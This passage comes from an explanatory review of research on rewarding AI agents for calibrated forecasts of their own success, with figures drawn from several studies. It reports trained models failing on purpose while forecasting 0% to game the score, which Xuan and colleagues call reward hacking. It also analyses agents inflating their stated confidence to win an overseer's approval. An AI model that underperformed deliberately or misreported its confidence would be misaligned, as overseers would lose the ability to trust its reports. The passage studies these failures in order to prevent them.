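| HotpotQA, needed paragraphs often missing | Success only | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| | Sum | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, average | Success only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
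| | Sum | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, comes from test questions that include both paragraphs needed for the answer. The small losses in accuracy on the two HotpotQA sets are within the margins of error, about 3 and 4 percentage points.

The model also learned something about individual questions. If its forecast had always been its average accuracy, its Brier score would have been 0.24 with the paragraphs present and 0.25 with some missing. It scored 0.21 and 0.19, so its forecasts were more informative when paragraphs were missing. This is encouraging for feasibility estimates, but a question with missing paragraphs isn't quite an infeasible task, because the model may remember the answer from its original training.

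In one example, the researchers asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas and removed the paragraphs that gave it. The model trained on success alone answered "American". The model trained on the sum answered "French", based on his appearances in French and Italian films, and stated a probability of 0.4. The expected answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so 0.4 was a reasonable forecast for a near miss. The model still gave an answer because the sum included no reward for declining.

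Calibration varied widely across the six unfamiliar sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The model's calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it answered only 12% correctly. Its Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have received by always stating 0.12. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on success alone had the lower calibration error, 0.09 against 0.30. That model was almost always highly confident, and it happened to be right 91% of the time.

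Training on mathematics gave similar results. With 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, adding the forecast score to the reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% without it. In another version, the researchers first showed the model 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the analyses. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

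The experiments also offer evidence on whether success-only training makes models overconfident. On the six unfamiliar sets, calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after training on success, while accuracy hardly changed. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. However, the researchers used different prompts to get probabilities from the two models, which may account for some of the difference.

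Asking for the written analysis accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers asked the success-only model for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on the sum to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the success-only model's. Skipping the analysis also cut its average response from 249 to 113 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), compared with 92 for the success-only model.

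A developer might get much of the benefit without changing the agent's reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B only to forecast whether the success-only model's answers were correct. On HotpotQA with the paragraphs present, the forecaster's calibration error was 0.07 and its AUROC 0.66, close to the 0.03 and 0.69 of the model trained on the sum. On unfamiliar questions, the forecaster was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.68. Running a second large model takes a lot of compute, but the answering model can't increase its reward through the forecaster's score by failing on purpose.

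They also compared the sum with a fixed reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know". The model trained with the fixed reward was less well calibrated when they later made it answer every question and state a probability, with a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA. This reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 0.5.

### Whether models learn to fail on purpose

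Damani and colleagues also removed the reward for correctness and trained on the Brier score alone, starting from the model they had already trained on success. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 0%. It gave empty or trivial answers with a stated probability of 0, which is the best possible strategy when *L* = 0.

A guessing game tested the log score at equal weights. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with a stated probability of 0. With the Brier score in the sum, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With the log score, it answered −1 nearly every time and got none right, yet its calibration error was 0.

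On HotpotQA, the same log-score reward produced no sign of deliberate failure, and accuracy was 59.5%. Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary questions in July 2026, using a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained it separately on four sets of questions under different rewards. On the hardest questions in each set, its accuracy was:

| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
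|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 32% | 42% | 21% | 66% |
| Success plus Brier, weight 1 | 31% | 40% | 20% | 65% |
| Success plus Brier, weight 2 | 32% | 0% | 10% | 65% |
| Success plus log, weight 1 | 27% | 0% | 2% | 65% |
| Success plus log, weight 0.19 | 31% | 43% | 21% | 65% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The failures mostly match the theory. With a Brier weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of success-only training. With a Brier weight of 2, deliberate failure earns more reward than trying when the chance of success is below 50%, and the model stopped trying altogether on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the questions with paragraphs removed, it lost over half its accuracy on the hardest ones but only about a sixth on the easiest (63% to 53%), as expected if it fails deliberately when its chance of success is low. By the end of training, it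 sometimes answered "Unknown" and gave a probability of 0.

But a model with an incentive to fail on purpose won't necessarily learn to do so in training. On the hardest Big-Math problems, the model succeeded only about a third of the time, well below the break-even point of 0.5, yet a Brier weight of 2 made no difference to its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns to fail on purpose. Accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Their rule that gives a reward of *x* for a success and *x* + ln(1 − *x*) for a failure creates no incentive to fail, but accuracy on the hardest DeepMath problems was 29% with it.

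The low-weight log score worked because it meets the theorem's condition whenever the stated probability is at least 1/203. Limiting forecasts to that range would remove the remaining incentive.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) guards against what it calls the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut by adjusting the reward based on the model's results on each question before training. The model loses reward for a wrong answer to a question it previously always got right, and gains extra reward for a correct answer to one it always got wrong. For an agent, this would require running every task in full several times before training.

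### Training the forecast without the answer

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) reward only the model's stated confidence, not its answer. The model first answers a question. The training procedure then holds that answer fixed, asks for a confidence from 0 to 10 and adjusts the model only for that confidence. The reward is the log score, with probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999.

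This method is equivalent to setting *L* to 0 in the sum, which made Damani and colleagues' model collapse. The model doesn't collapse here because the forecast score never reinforces the text of the answer, so the model gets no credit for answering badly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, wanted to improve calibration while keeping the model's performance on the questions stable.

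Accuracy was indeed stable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 63.1% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly both before and after training on that dataset. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved on both measures, and their accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. But two, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, still had calibration errors of 0.15 and 0.13 after training.

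The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar separation. They took their success-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated probability. On HotpotQA, accuracy held at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, versus 0.69 with the summed reward. They suspect that a model already trained on success is a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to forecast help each other. The two papers used different models, questions and scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't establish whether separating the forecast from the answer makes the forecast less informative.

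This separation would keep the forecast score from affecting an agent's decision to stop. At a cost of 0.04, its threshold for stopping would stay at 0.04, as under the success reward alone, and training would give it no new reason to act on a low forecast. The developer could still read the forecast and end the work, but a scale from 0 to 10 is too coarse for this decision. Its lowest two values stand for probabilities of 0 and 0.1, so the agent couldn't report whether its probability was above or below 0.04.

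## Training agents to forecast the outcome of a whole task

An agent working through a 30-step task has to forecast along the way, because a forecast at the end comes too late to save any work. Developers can't mark an individual step as a success or a failure, so they wait until the attempt ends and score every forecast against the final result.

### One outcome for every step

Suppose an agent states a probability of success *x* at some step, and *y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier loss for that step is (*x* − *y*)², so the agent minimizes its expected loss by stating its actual estimate of the probability of success, *p*, at every step.

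Each step is labeled with the outcome of the whole attempt, so a step can get a 0 even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, if a coding agent opens the right file at step 3 and ruins the program at step 20, the label for step 3 is 0. Other attempts that look the same at step 3 succeed and get a 1. The average of these labels is the share of attempts that succeed, which is what the agent should forecast at step 3. *StopLoss* (2026) relies on the same averaging to train a separate monitor that ends failing attempts. It labels every part of a failed attempt "abort", including the opening steps.

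Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues studied such forecasts for robots in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026). They showed that the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss at each step is the value function, the expected future reward that many reinforcement learning methods already estimate.

This connection gives developers a less noisy label, because an honest forecast equals the average of the forecasts the agent will make one step later. Say an agent with a 30% chance of success is about to run a test. Half the time the test passes and the chance rises to 60%, and half the time it fails and the chance drops to 0. The developer can train the forecast before the test towards the forecast after it, and use the final outcome only at the last step. The labels are then 0.6 or 0, with a variance of 0.09, instead of 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.21. But with this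 method, called temporal-difference learning, errors in later forecasts spread to earlier ones. In Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' tests of separate success predictors, the method still beat training every step on the final outcome, for every combination of robot model and benchmark.

The same property implies that the average forecast over a fixed set of attempts shouldn't drift as the work goes on, which developers can check quickly. The forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment fail this check because their average fell steeply.

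An agent's confidence in its next action cannot replace a forecast of the task's outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that is moving without holding anything. The robot may be unsure whether to open or close its gripper, but the choice makes no difference to the task.

### Six attempts at the same task

Ashutosh Hathidara, of the software company SAP, trained language-model agents to make such forecasts in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026. At each step, the agent wrote an action and its confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts of up to 30 steps at each training task, and Hathidara labeled every step with the result of its attempt.

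The forecast reward for a step was 1 − (*x* − *y*)², plus 0.2 for writing the number in the right format and a small extra term for spreading out the forecasts. Training then strengthened or weakened what the agent wrote at that step according to the sum of two differences:

(attempt's success − group's success rate) + (step's forecast reward − group's average forecast reward)

This method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. It weights the success reward and the Brier score equally, so each step only just meets the condition for the agent to gain nothing by failing on purpose.

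Suppose all six attempts at a task fail. Their success rewards are all equal to the average, so training on success alone would teach the agent nothing. But if three attempts opened with a forecast of 0.1 and three with 0.6, their Brier rewards for that step are 0.99 and 0.64. The average over these opening steps is 0.815, so the low forecasts get +0.175 and the high ones get −0.175. The agent learns to state a lower probability for that task from the first step on.

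### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara began with recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at tasks in ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The model read each record up to some step, then wrote the next action and a forecast of the task's outcome. It received a reward of up to 0.5 for repeating the recorded action, 0.2 for the format and 0.3 for the forecast.

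| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AUROC after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| AUROC from step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest forecasts succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step, up from between 1.1 and 1.6 times. But in two of the three environments, a developer could have predicted success better from just how far the attempt had got and how much the model wrote (last row). The trained model's forecasts did contain information beyond these two measures. After Hathidara removed the part that the measures could explain, the trained model's AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to 0.5 in all three environments.

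On WebShop, Hathidara also compared six ways of scoring the forecast, including the Brier and log scores, a reward for ranking successes above failures, and the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which isn't proper. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, compared with 0.56 for training without a forecast score.

This doesn't make properness unimportant, because an improper rule mainly harms calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

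The training procedure made a bigger difference than the scoring rule. With the ranking reward plus a spread term, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while a variant that compares each output with the average of the others in its group reached 0.80 and 0.88. In a group of eight, an output's difference from the average of the others is just 8/7 times its difference from the average of the whole group, so the change of baseline can hardly explain the gap. One possible explanation is that the GRPO runs on recorded data also divided by the standard deviation, a step that distorted forecasts in other experiments.

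### A live agent in ALFWorld

For the live agent, Hathidara ran 120 rounds of training, each with six attempts at each of four tasks, and tested the trained agents on 128 new tasks. A control agent's reward depended only on success and the number format. The rewards for the other four agents also included a forecast score. For two of them, this was a "balanced" Brier score, which gave the successes and failures in each group equal total weight. All four rewards also included either a mid-scale term, which favors forecasts near 0.5, or a dispersion term, which favors forecasts far from the group's average.

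| Training | Task success | ECE, all steps | Brier score, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success among the most confident tenth of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.42 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 49% |
| Success and format | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.253 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Brier, mid-scale | 19.4% | 0.12 | 0.052 | 0.76 | 56% |
| Balanced Brier, mid-scale | 19.7% | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.77 | 61% |
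| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.79 | 64% |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.74 | 66% |

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of this improvement came from learning how rarely they succeed. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful ones, because failed attempts last much longer (if every failure used all 30 steps, a success took about seven). In the trained and control agents' tests, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successes. Always stating that share would have given a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the four agents' actual scores.

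The results for early steps are better evidence that the agents learned to discriminate. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The success rate among the most confident tenth of these steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.

The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps fell slightly for all four agents. None of the changes was statistically significant, and each was calculated from between 7 and 13 tasks that had both successes and failures. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no agent passed it.

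The clearest change came at the first step. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent always started with a confidence of exactly 50, and it ranked tasks well only after seeing the result of its first action. Training raised AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. A developer could therefore skip hopeless tasks a step or two earlier, but wouldn't choose tasks any better. Among the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the untrained agent succeeded in 36% of attempts and the trained agents in 35% or 36%.

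In TextWorld, training with the Brier score and the mid-scale term raised task success from 14.6% to 26.2%. The agent also seemed to get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its AUROC within tasks rose by 0.27 at the first step (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43) and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but didn't rise over whole attempts. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the forecast score, because a control agent trained only on success and format had an AUROC within tasks of 0.52 over the first three steps, compared with 0.51 for the agent trained on forecasts.

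Each live result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between the four rewards may be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved slightly in ALFWorld, from an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, but this could also be chance. The agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of live WebShop attempts, which is too few to draw conclusions about forecasts for the same task.

Hathidara concludes that telling attempts apart requires training that contrasts attempts at the same task. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a separate monitor for coding agents this way, pairing a successful attempt with a failed one at a similar stage and training the monitor to prefer the successful one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites savings of 14.6% to 20.4% of the agent's text when the monitor restarted unpromising attempts,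 though this interrupted 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The monitor learns only to rank attempts, so a developer who needs a probability must still fit its scores to outcomes.

### What the reward for mid-scale forecasts does

Hathidara added the mid-scale term to keep forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 1. It equals 4*x* × (1 − *x*), which is 1 at *x* = 0.5 and 0 at both ends. With a weight of *v* on this term, the expected reward for stating *x* is

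1 − *p* × (1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)² + 4*v* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Its slope with respect to *x* is −2(*x* − *p*) + 4*v* × (1 − 2*x*). Setting the slope to 0 and collecting the terms in *x* gives the best report:

*x* = (*p* + 2*v*) / (1 + 4*v*)

At Hathidara's weight of 0.1, this is (*p* + 0.2) / 1.4, which equals *p* only when *p* is 0.5, so the combined reward is no longer proper.

| Chance of success | Best report |
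|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 |

The measured forecasts fit the formula fairly well. With 5.7% of steps belonging to successes, the formula gives an average forecast of 0.18, and the agent trained on the plain Brier score with the mid-scale term averaged 0.16. The two agents trained with the dispersion term averaged about 0.08 and had half that agent's calibration error.

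If an attempt costs 0.04 and a developer stops the agent whenever its forecast is below that, the developer would never stop an agent trained with the mid-scale term, because its best report is 0.14 even when failure is certain. The developer could raise the threshold to 0.17, provided that the agent has learned to give the best report. The term also brings forecasts closer together, so two beliefs 0.10 apart become reports 0.07 apart. In theory this leaves their order unchanged, but in WebShop runs on recorded data with the ranking reward, AUROC fell from 0.75 without the term to 0.68 at a weight of 0.1.

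The alternatives aren't proper either. The dispersion term is four times the squared distance from the group's average forecast, *a*, capped at 1. If *a* stays fixed, the same calculation gives a best report of *p* + 2/3 × (*p* − *a*), which exaggerates every difference from the average. When *a* is 0.2, an agent with a 30% chance of success should state 0.37, and one with a 5% chance should state 0. Under the balanced Brier score, if one of six attempts succeeds, that success counts as much as the five failures together, so the best single forecast for all six is 0.5 instead of 1/6.

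All four forecast rewards in the live ALFWorld experiment therefore favoured somewhat dishonest reports. Hathidara didn't train a live agent on success and the Brier score alone, so these results don't show whether the forecasts would have collapsed without an added term.

### Scoring the first, the last or every forecast

A developer who scores only the forecast made before the first step teaches the agent to judge tasks. This suits the decision whether to start, but it gives no practice in using what the agent finds out later. It also changes what success is worth. With equal weights on success and the Brier score, an agent that has stated *x* earns 1 − (1 − *x*)² if it succeeds and −*x*² if it fails, a difference of

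1 − (1 − *x*)² + *x*² = 2*x*

After an opening forecast of 0.1, success is worth only 0.2 more than failure. If continuing carries a penalty of 0.04, the agent will give up unless its chance of success is above 20%, even if the work has started to go well. After an opening forecast of 0.9, success is worth 1.8 more than failure, so the agent will continue even if its chance is just over 2%. A feasibility estimate doesn't affect the decision to continue in this way, because the agent's later work can't change the label.

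Scoring every forecast gives the agent practice at forecasting while it can still stop. But if the developer simply adds up the scores over an attempt, failure can score higher than success. Suppose an agent states a probability of 0.1 at each of ten steps and then unexpectedly finds a solution. At a Brier weight of 1, success earns a reward of 1 but increases the forecast penalty by 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8 per step, or 8 in total, so the agent would do better to discard the solution. To prevent this, the weights over the whole attempt must add up to no more than the success reward. With a reward of 1 and 30 equally weighted steps, each weight can be at most 1/30.

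Adding up the scores also affects how long the agent works. If each step earns 1 − (*x* − *y*)², a stuck agent can state 0 and collect another point for every useless step. If each step instead earns −(*x* − *y*)², an uncertain agent can avoid further penalties by ending early. The extra 1 doesn't change the best forecast at any one step, but it does change how many steps the agent has reason to take. Hathidara's training largely avoids these problems by crediting each step with only its own forecast score, relative to the group's average.

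Even then, most of the forecasts come from long failed attempts. This may have made Hathidara's agents too pessimistic early on. About 19% of the first three steps belonged to successful attempts, but the agents with the dispersion term stated an average probability of only 0.10 or 0.11 at those steps. They may have learned to state low probabilities mostly from the late steps of failed attempts.

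Useful evidence also arrives at different stages in different tasks. To handle this, *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a separate predictor on attempts cut off at random points and lets it wait to predict until it is confident. When the predictor could end an attempt once it was 90% confident of success or failure, it ended 45% of attempts on one benchmark, with 84% of those predictions correct, and 37% on another, with 90% correct.

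If the developer scores only the last forecast, the agent is scored when it has the most evidence, and it has a reason to gather more. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents search for information and then forecast world events. The negative Brier score can safely be their whole reward because they can't change the outcome of an event such as an election to make it easier to predict. An agent rewarded only for forecasting its own success could fail on purpose and predict failure.

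In January 2026, Xuan and colleagues trained three small models as search agents to answer questions using a local copy of Wikipedia, and scored the confidence they stated with their final answers. Compared with training on success alone, giving equal weight to success and the Brier score lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 43% to 22% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 46% to 29% for Qwen3-4B. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same set from 61% to 65%, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 41% to 24%.

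The forecasts of the two models that lost accuracy looked excellent, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92. A model that deliberately failed tasks and forecast 0% for them would produce this pattern. For Qwen2.5-3B, the calibration error and the Brier score were both 0.091, as they would be if the model stated only 0% or 100%. Xuan and colleagues call the result reward hacking.

At equal weights, an honest attempt should still earn more than giving up, but only slightly. An attempt with a 20% chance of a correct answer has an expected reward of 0.2² = 0.04. A Brier weight of 1/3 raises this to 0.2 − 0.16/3 = 0.147. At that weight, accuracy recovered to 44% for both models, and their AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.72, still above the 0.60 and 0.63 from training on success alone. A developer should therefore check that the agent is still completing tasks before trusting a rise in AUROC.

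Xuan and colleagues also found that the effect of success-only training on confidence depended on the tool. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset that every version of Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, average confidence was 0.88 without tools, 0.90 with search and 0.95 after training with search. On wrong answers to AIME mathematics problems from 2024, average confidence fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.87 after training with a tool that runs code. They suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often produces an error.

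### Paying for a declaration instead

A developer can skip the probability and pay the agent for correctly declaring that a task is impossible. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, did this in December 2025 for puzzles and mathematics problems. They used programs to prove that some of the puzzles had no solution, for instance by blocking every route through a maze, and a language model to plant contradictions in mathematics problems. The training set had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, and the reward was:

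| What the model does | Problem is solvable | Problem is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 1 | cannot happen |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Declares the problem unsolvable | −0.5 | 1 |

Let *f* be the model's probability that the problem is solvable, and *s* its chance of solving it if so. Attempting the problem is worth *f* × *s*, and declaring it unsolvable is worth (1 − *f*) − 0.5*f*. The model should declare the problem unsolvable when

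*f* < 1 / (1.5 + *s*)

If the model always solves solvable problems, *s* is 1 and the threshold is 0.4, so it should declare a problem unsolvable when it is more than 60% sure that it is. For a weak model with *s* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.625, so it needs to be only 37.5% sure. Such a model might believe that a problem is probably solvable and still earn more by calling it unsolvable. A scoring rule applied to a feasibility estimate doesn't have this fault, because the best number to state is *f* whatever the model's skill.

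Peng and colleagues try to distinguish the model's skill from the problem's solvability by also letting the model answer that a problem is beyond its capabilities. The reward for this answer is positive when the model's success rate in the current group of attempts is below a target, and negative when it is above. This reduces the incentive to call hard problems unsolvable, but the reward for calling a problem unsolvable stays the same.

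After 320 training steps, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of the unsolvable test problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, recognised 76.4% of the unsolvable problems, up from 41.7%, but solved only 25.5% of the solvable ones, up from 23.0%. It solved none of the solvable mazes and declared 95% of the easier impossible ones unsolvable, so it may have learned to call any maze unsolvable.

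Shorter runs of 120 steps with Qwen3-4B separated the effect of the penalty from that of the unsolvable training problems:

| Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |

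When every training problem is solvable, declaring a problem unsolvable can only reduce the model's reward, so the penalty teaches the model to stop doing it. After such training, the smaller model recognised 4.2% of unsolvable problems. Developers who filter infeasible tasks out of an agent's training set would therefore make the agent worse at recognising such tasks if they added a penalty for false stops.

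The skill carried over unevenly. The trained 4-billion-parameter model recognised 87% of unsolvable logic puzzles of an unfamiliar type, up from 69%, but only 16% of unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, up from 0%. It recognised 40% of the mathematics problems with hidden contradictions. These results come from one main training run. The model could also read each problem in full before answering, so the results don't show whether an agent would recognise a blocker that appears halfway through its work.

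The threshold a model learns may also differ from the calculated one because Peng and colleagues divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. In *EchoSpec* (2026), search agents lose 0.1 for a wrong answer and get 0 for declining a question that has an answer. They should answer such a question whenever their chance of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or 9%. But when rewards were divided by the standard deviation, agents declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. If half of a group answer wrongly and half decline, their rewards of −0.1 and 0 become −1 and +1, so a small penalty affects training as much as a large one.

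Zhang and colleagues give a larger reward for declining a question when the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, *p*, is lower. In the simplest version, before an adjustment for each batch, declining earns 1 − *p* and answering has an expected reward of *p*, so the agent should decline when *p* is below 50%. This rewards the agent for knowing its own limits, and it earns the same reward for declining a question that has no answer as for declining one that is merely too hard.

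The reward for a single declaration also fixes one threshold, and a low threshold is awkward to set. Suppose an agent completes every feasible task it attempts, and a developer wants it to stop only when *f* is below 0.04. With a reward of 1 for a correct declaration, the penalty for a false one would have to be 23. Without any penalty, the reward for a correct declaration would have to be about 0.042, which gives the agent little incentive to learn to recognise infeasible tasks. If the cost of an attempt later changed, the developer would have to retrain the agent, whereas a stated probability could still be used with a new threshold.

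## When the forecast itself decides whether work continues

A developer can use an agent's stated probability to decide when to stop work only if the agent remains honest when its answer affects that decision. If the developer ends an attempt whenever the probability falls below a cut-off, the agent has a stake in the decision as well as in its score, like Boutilier's weather forecaster.

### How far the best report moves

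Suppose the developer lets the agent continue with a probability equal to the number it states, *x*, and continuing is worth *b* to the agent. Each extra unit of stated probability then brings a bonus of *b*. If the agent believes *p* and the Brier score has weight *w*, its expected reward is

*b* × *x* − *w* × (*x* − *p*)² − *w* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The slope with respect to *x* is *b* − 2*w* × (*x* − *p*), which is 0 at

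*x* = *p* + *b*/(2*w*)

With *b* = 0.1 and *w* = 1, the agent should state a number 0.05 above its belief, up to a maximum of 1. A developer who knows *b* can subtract the 0.05. This correction is harder if the value of continuing varies between tasks.

A sharp cut-off does more damage. Suppose the forecast is a feasibility estimate, so the task itself fixes the label and the developer can score the forecast even if the work ends. The agent completes every feasible task, success earns 1, the Brier score has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. If the agent believes *f*, which is below 0.5, and says so, the work ends and its expected reward is −*f* × (1 − *f*). If it states 0.5, the work continues and it expects

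*f* − *f* × (1 − *f*) − (0.5 − *f*)²

Exaggerating raises the agent's expected total reward when *f* is greater than (0.5 − *f*)², which rearranges to *f*² − 2*f* + 0.25 < 0 and holds when *f* > 1 − √0.75, or about 0.13. The agent therefore does best by reporting exactly 0.5 for every belief between 0.13 and 0.5. With a belief of 0.3, it gains 0.3 in expected success reward and loses 0.04 on the forecast. The developer sees many forecasts of 0.5 and can't tell which of those tasks have a 15% chance of success.

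Low cut-offs are worse because the agent needs to exaggerate less to reach them. With a cut-off of 0.04, an agent that believes 0.01 and states 0.04 lowers its expected forecast score by 0.0009, but continuing gives it a 1% chance of earning 1. The agent should state 0.04 for every belief from about 0.0015 up to 0.04, so the rule would stop almost no tasks. The log score is more sensitive near 0, so at the same weight the agent would exaggerate only beliefs above about 0.013. Giving the forecast score more weight also narrows the range of beliefs the agent would exaggerate, but no weight eliminates it, because just below the cut-off the penalty shrinks with the square of the distance while the gain from continuing hardly changes.

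### A general proof, and a test by selection

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, May 2026) proves general versions of both results. In the paper's model, an agent states its confidence before acting, and an overseer approves or refuses. Stating higher confidence never lowers the chance of approval. The agent receives a task reward between 0 and 1 if approved and 0 if refused. Only the agent knows its true chance of success, which on some tasks is below the level needed for approval.

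Under these premises, an agent facing a sharp bar exaggerates whenever the payoff from approval exceeds the forecast weight *w* times the squared distance from its belief to the bar. If the chance of approval instead rises gradually with the stated probability, the exaggeration is again approximately *b*/(2*w*), where *b* is now the payoff from approval times the steepness of the approval rule at the agent's belief.

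The "trilemma" is that an agent can't always choose the most valuable action, report honestly and get approval. This follows almost directly from the premises, because an agent that honestly reports a probability below the approval threshold is refused. A developer who wants agents to stop on infeasible tasks wants those refusals, so the impossibility matters little. The real problem is that agents may exaggerate their probabilities to get approval, which is slow to detect. About 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5%, and about 2,400 for one of 0.05, according to Lovén and colleagues' formula.

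The overseer can allow for the exaggeration by raising its approval threshold. Suppose it wants to approve only tasks with a chance of at least 0.5, and approval is always worth 0.04 to the agent. With a Brier weight of 1, it should set the threshold at 0.5 + √0.04 = 0.7. An agent with a belief of 0.5 then does equally well by stating 0.5 or 0.7, and one with a lower belief does better by stating its true belief. The overseer makes the right decisions, but agents report 0.7 for every belief between 0.5 and 0.7. If approval is worth 1, the threshold would have to be 1.5, which no stated probability can reach. The method also requires approval to be worth the same on every task.

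It is less certain that training would find the exaggerated report. Lovén and colleagues prove that gradient-based training pushes an honest agent's numbers up under the Brier score if the numbers scatter symmetrically around their average and have no upper or lower limit. Stated probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the paper gives examples where limits make training push the numbers down instead. With a sharp bar, exaggerations too small to reach it only reduce the reward, so an agent that never happens to state a number above the bar might stay honest.

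Their experiment doesn't settle this because it involved no training. Qwen-2.5-7B gave 32 answers to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, in each of five runs. A program then chose the highest-scoring answer from a group of up to 32. An answer's score was its negative Brier score, calculated from whether the answer was correct, plus a bonus if its confidence was at or above the bar. Six group sizes, six bonus weights, three bars and five runs made 540 configurations.

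With groups of 32 and no bonus, selection halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, that score was 0.113 (41%) higher than with no bonus. The chosen answers' confidence also clustered just above the bar, as the theory predicts. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a bar of 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection and 19.2% with random selection. Average exaggeration rose with the bonus and levelled off once the bonus weighed as much as the Brier score. Two other open models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, showed the same effects.

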